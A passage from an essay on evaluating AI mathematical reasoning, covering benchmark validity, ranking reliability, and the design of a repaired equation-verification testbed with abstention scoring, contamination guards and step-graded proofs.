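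Lampinen's main evidence from AI is that general-purpose models have refuted long-standing conjectures, and that performance at the Mathematical Olympiad improved when strict symbolic structure was removed. In 2024, Google DeepMind's system reached the silver-medal standard working in Lean, but needed people to translate the problems into Lean. A year later, a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold. The models had also improved by then, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much the change of language contributed.

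The translation tasks give this account some independent support. A program that manipulated symbols exactly would do equally well with letters or punctuation marks, but GPT-4o did far worse when the symbols were unfamiliar. We would expect this from a model that had learned approximate habits from text, although the harder version also had slightly more rules.

If Lampinen is right, networks' success in mathematics removes one old reason for thinking that they could never reason. But a model with good mathematical intuition may still have poor intuition about law or medicine, because such intuition comes from experience, and a model may have much more useful practice in one subject than in another. Davis could accept the whole account of how networks do mathematics and still ask where they will get practice in open-world subjects.

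The experiments by Yin and colleagues partly support each side. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model, had trained on 230,000 questions with checkable answers from many subjects, 46 times as many prompts as their own models used. It scored 65.0% on Arena-Hard, while the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems scored 64.2%. Adding checkable questions, even varied ones, had done almost nothing for open-ended requests, as Davis might have predicted. The chat-trained model reached 79.4% without any verified answers, so improvement did not require flawless data. But its reward model had been trained on a large collection of human preferences, and another language model judged the responses. In an open-world task such as planning an evacuation, the plan that a judge prefers may still fail.

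## What an adequate testbed would have to include

The faults that critics found in the equation datasets are common in AI benchmarks. Bean and colleagues narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences to 445 that introduced a language model benchmark. A team of 29 experts answered a fixed set of questions about each one, and nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

About 78% of the papers defined the ability they wanted to measure, but almost half of those definitions are disputed. At least 27% of the benchmarks included problems that the designers chose because they were easy to obtain, while only 17% drew any problems at random. 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability, and only 16% gave margins of error or used statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers agreed only moderately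 on a sample of 46 papers that they reviewed twice.

Bean and colleagues recommend that designers define the ability they want to measure, measure nothing else, choose representative problems, explain the limits of any reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse the models' errors, and justify the claim that the test measures the ability.

The choice of problems and the answer format can both limit what a test measures. The AIME contest bars calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and a high score doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers. In GSM8K, a model can plan a solution correctly and still be marked wrong for an arithmetic slip, so Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with an expression, such as 12 × 7 + 5, for the grading program to work out.

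### When rankings can be trusted

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has studied when a benchmark's rankings can be trusted even though its scores cannot. He considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that their main scientific product is rankings, not scores. In one experiment, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as the photograph collection ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as possible. They retrained the main network designs on ImageNot from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

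Those designs had all trained on the same data, whereas language models train on different and mostly undisclosed text. A worse model may therefore rank higher because it has had more practice on similar problems. Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same practice before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tried a version of this that needs no separate training data. Two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, ranked the models differently before this practice and much more similarly after it. This suggests that unequal practice caused much of the disagreement, though two tests can agree and still share a flaw.

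The equation networks all trained on the same equations, yet their ranking changed on a new run of the generator. Some designs may learn the giveaway patterns in flawed data better than others, so the data must be fixed before Hardt's remedy of equal training can work.

Hardt also warns that when a benchmark combines many tasks, adding weak models can change the order of the best ones. If model A beats model B at algebra and trigonometry but loses at logarithms, A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. If two weak models are then added that come last in algebra and trigonometry but fall between B and A in logarithms, A's average rank becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.67. B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. A test with several families of equations should therefore publish the score for each family.

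### Building equations that differ in one step

A repaired equation-verification test would begin with a precise statement of the equations it represents. For example, the equations might contain three variables, small whole numbers, basic arithmetic, sine and cosine, with a depth of at most 6 and every variable between −10 and 10. If the test also included square roots, the range would determine whether √(x²) = x counts as true, because that equation fails when x is negative.

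Davis proposed making each false equation with many valid steps and one invalid one. Combining this with the sets of four that Evans and colleagues used for logical formulas gives groups like this:

| Equation | Verdict |
|---|---|
| sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y | True |
| sin(x + y) = sin x cos x + cos y sin y | False |
| sin(x + y) cos(x − y) = sin x cos x + cos y sin y | True |
| sin(x + y) cos(x − y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y | False |

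The first two equations differ in a single invalid step, which swaps the x and y inside the two cosines, and the last two differ in the same way. Every left side and every right side appears once in a true equation and once in a false one, so reading only one side would not help a network. Counting symbols would not help either, because the true and false versions contain exactly the same symbols.

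A program can find such groups by searching for pairs of true equations whose right sides become identical after one exchange. It can then make them harder by applying the same valid steps to all four equations, such as replacing x with x + z throughout. It has to recheck the false equations after each step, because a substitution can make one true. For example, replacing y with x in the second equation gives sin(2x) = 2 sin x cos x, which is an identity.

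### Measuring coverage and holding out a generator

The designer can measure coverage by listing every short expression and seeing which identities the generator misses. Suppose the list uses four symbols (x, y, z and 1), two operations that join expressions (addition and multiplication) and two functions (sine and cosine). If N(d) is the number of expressions with depth at most d, then N(1) = 4 and

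N(d + 1) = 4 + 2N(d)² + 2N(d).

This gives 44 expressions up to depth 2, 3,964 up to depth 3, about 31 million up to depth 4, and about two quadrillion up to depth 5. A program can evaluate all expressions up to depth 3 at the same random points, group those with matching values, and confirm the matches by algebra. The list would include both sides of the distributive law, x(y + z) = xy + xz, so this check would have immediately shown that the 2018 axioms omitted it.

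An exhaustive list becomes impractical beyond depth 4. It also consists largely of trivial rearrangements, so a generator could produce most of it and still miss the identities that mathematicians use. A reference work provides a second basis for comparison. *Beyond LLM Judge* counts 8,833 numbered equations in the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, 518 of them in the chapter on elementary functions. The designer could select those that fit the stated class and report how many the generator can produce.

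The training equations could come from the generator and the final test equations from the same reference work, so that a network could not rely on patterns specific to the generator. To make the false test equations, the designer could alter true ones as *Beyond LLM Judge* did, using errors from its own project's history. Scores on the two sources could differ considerably, as they did when Barket and colleagues moved from their own generators to Maple's test suite.

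### Baselines and credit for abstaining

A language model's score on this test would need to be compared with at least three others. A model that sees only symbol counts should score 50% on the groups of four, and a higher score would mean that the generator has a fault. Random evaluation should score close to 100%, which would show what a language model could achieve just by running a few lines of code. If it scores lower, the designer should check the labels. A computer algebra system's score shows how well standard rules can verify the equations, unless the designer also used that system to label them.

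The computer algebra system should also get credit for leaving an equation undecided instead of giving a wrong answer. A simple rule gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. If a system thinks its answer has probability p of being right, answering gains points on average when

p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ/(1 + λ).

With λ = 9, a system should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

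This rule could have reversed the comparison between SymPy and the best network of Arabshahi and colleagues. The network labelled 97.2% of the equations correctly and 2.8% wrongly, so with λ = 9 it would score 97.2 − 9 × 2.8 = 72.0. SymPy labelled 81.7% correctly, and if it left all the others undecided, it would score 81.7. With λ = 3, the network would still score higher, at 88.8. It might also do better in both cases if it could abstain when its confidence was low. The right value of λ varies with how much harm a wrong answer does, so the designer has to fix it before seeing any results.

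The equations in a group of four resemble one another, so each group should count as one item when calculating the margin of error. A strict score would give credit only for labelling all four correctly, which a system guessing at random would do once in 16 tries on average. With 1,000 groups and a score of 90%, the margin of error would be about 1.9 percentage points either way.

### Fresh problems and checkable proofs

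The designer can guard against contamination by generating a new test for each round from a random starting number. Publishing an encrypted copy of that number beforehand, and the key afterwards, would let anyone recreate the problems and confirm that nobody had changed them. New equations prevent a model from recalling stored answers, but developers can still train it on other equations from the same generator. The second source of equations has to guard against that, and it will need replacing once developers start training on it too.

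The test could also require a certificate, as the SAIR challenge does. For the false equation sin(x + y) = sin x cos x + cos y sin y, the values x = π/2 and y = 0 would be enough, because they make the left side 1 and the right side 0. For a true equation, the certificate would be a derivation in which a program can check each step. The generator already has these derivations, because it builds its true equations by valid steps. For a model that can run code, the proofs would be more informative than the counterexamples, since trying random values refutes most false equations almost immediately.

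### How ReasoningMath-Plus grades steps

Many mathematical problems have no convenient formal proof, so some benchmarks grade the written steps instead. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasoningMath-Plus, which has 150 problems in logic, number theory, counting and spatial reasoning. For each problem, people wrote a skeleton, a list of 2 to 10 intermediate conclusions needed to reach the answer. A language model, Gemini-3-Pro, compares each step of a solution with the skeleton and marks the step valid (1) or invalid (0).

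If a solution has N steps with marks v₁ to v_N, its score out of 10 is

S = max(0, (10/N) Σvᵢ − length penalty − first-error penalty).

The length penalty depends on r, the difference between N and the number of steps in a reference solution, divided by the reference number. The penalty is 4r·eʳ, or 1.5 times that for solutions that are too short, up to a maximum of 3 points. The first-error penalty is 5 points if the first step is wrong and shrinks as the first error comes later, on the assumption that an early mistake spoils all the steps that follow.

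Suppose the reference has five steps and a model writes eight, all valid. Then r = 0.6 and the formula gives a length penalty of 4.4, which the cap reduces to 3, so a flawless solution scores 7. If the first step is wrong and the other seven are valid, the solution starts at 8.75, loses 3 for length and 5 for the early error, and scores 0.75.

Zheng and colleagues collected 2,100 solutions from 14 models, and 996 had the right final answer. They call 66 of these "lucky guesses" because their steps scored 3 or less. Some may be, but the example shows that a long solution could also score below 3 if it has one early slip that the model later corrects. The true share of lucky guesses among the correct answers could therefore be lower than 6.6%.

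The grading is only moderately reliable. The judge's scores correlated at 0.64 with those of human graders. On a stricter measure of agreement, a judge given only the correct answer matched the human graders better than one that followed the skeleton (0.61 versus 0.44). Zheng and colleagues suggest that the skeleton makes the judge too rigid about valid solutions that use a different method.

Equation verification could avoid much of this problem, because each line of a derivation is an equation that a program can check. The test would also have to limit each step to one named rule, as Wankerl and colleagues' task does. Otherwise a model could write a few trivial lines and then jump to the conclusion.

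### Checking the answer key and the repair

Careful scoring doesn't help if the answer key is wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), specialists audited six physics benchmarks and found that most of the audited answers marked wrong reflected faulty questions, answer keys or grading. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on one benchmark, HLE-Physics, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, though the two figures don't cover exactly the same questions because the experts excluded some flawed ones. An audit of an equation test should also check answers marked right, since correcting only the apparent failures can raise a score but never lower it.

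Numerical checks can find errors that language models overlook. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, such a check flagged 41 statements that another dataset listed as correct, and experts found a defect in every one. One statement gave a bound on the error of certain approximations. The bound fails for the function eᶻ, but every AI judge in the comparison had accepted the statement. A numerical check can still miss an equation that fails only at isolated points, so the designer also needs a proof.

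Even a well-repaired test may be no better than the original at predicting how models perform on other tasks. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 models on four benchmarks of common sense and on revised versions of all four. Three of the four revisions ranked the models much as the originals had, and overall the revised tests were no better at predicting performance on eight related tasks. The models were fairly small and the subject was not mathematics, so the result may not carry over to equation tests. But it suggests that the designer of a repaired equation test should check whether its scores predict performance on other tasks, such as finding mistakes in students' derivations.

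### What the design gives up

Wide coverage weakens control over difficulty. In the groups of four, the designer can add one valid step at a time and measure how much accuracy falls. Identities from a reference work vary in subject, length and familiarity together, so it is hard to tell which of these made a problem difficult. Reporting each family separately helps, but it leaves fewer problems in each. If 1,000 groups cover 20 families, each family has 50, and the margin of error at a score of 90% grows from 1.9 points to about 8.3.

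Automatic grading biases a testbed toward problems with checkable answers. A program can confirm that an identity holds, but it can't judge whether the identity was worth finding or whether the proof is well explained. Human graders can judge both, but they are expensive, and Hardt argues that language models can do only some of their work. Model judges are biased in their own favour. When the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human grades would.

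Keeping test problems secret helps guard against contamination, but it also makes their faults harder to find. Davis could criticise the 2018 axioms in detail because they were online. Releasing the problems after the test would allow the same scrutiny, and a generator can easily produce replacements. Replacing released problems is much harder for First Proof, which needs new unpublished results for every round.

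### If the aim is only to compare learning methods

Some of these requirements matter only when a score supports a claim about ability. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo compares a benchmark that guides research to a compass, which has to point in the right direction but need not measure distance. A team misled by such a benchmark usually wastes a training run. If someone relies on a score to decide whether a system is ready for use, a mistake may harm people who had no part in the test.

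A researcher comparing two network designs can therefore do without certificates, credit for abstaining, and comparisons with random evaluation or computer algebra. If both networks train from scratch on the same equations, contamination is not a concern either. The testbed can cover a narrow range of equations, as long as the researcher claims only that one design is better on equations of that kind.

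A testbed still needs controls for shortcuts, because shortcuts can change how models rank as well as how they score. It also needs several training runs of each network and a second generator, since a lead of one or two points could otherwise come from chance or from the peculiarities of one generator.

### What existing tests provide

| Test | Coverage measured | Guard against shortcuts | New problems | Comparison with ordinary software | Credit for abstaining | Proof or steps graded |
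|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations of Arabshahi and colleagues | No | No | No | SymPy | No | No |
| GSM8K | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| ASyMOB | No | Changed versions | Partly | SymPy | No | No |
| SAIR challenge, Stage 2 | Yes | Proof required | Partly | Search programs | No | By Lean |
| ReasoningMath-Plus | No | Step scores | Partly | No | No | By a language model |
| First Proof, October | No | Experts read proofs | Yes | No | Yes | By experts |

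GSM8K meets none of these requirements, which matters less for a claim about grade-school mathematics than for one about logical reasoning.

The organisers of the SAIR challenge could draw on a complete list of 22 million implications, but volunteers had already published the answers. First Proof used new problems, but nobody can list all the research problems they are supposed to represent. A generated equation test could offer both a complete list and new problems, because its designer can list every short identity and still produce longer ones that no model has seen.
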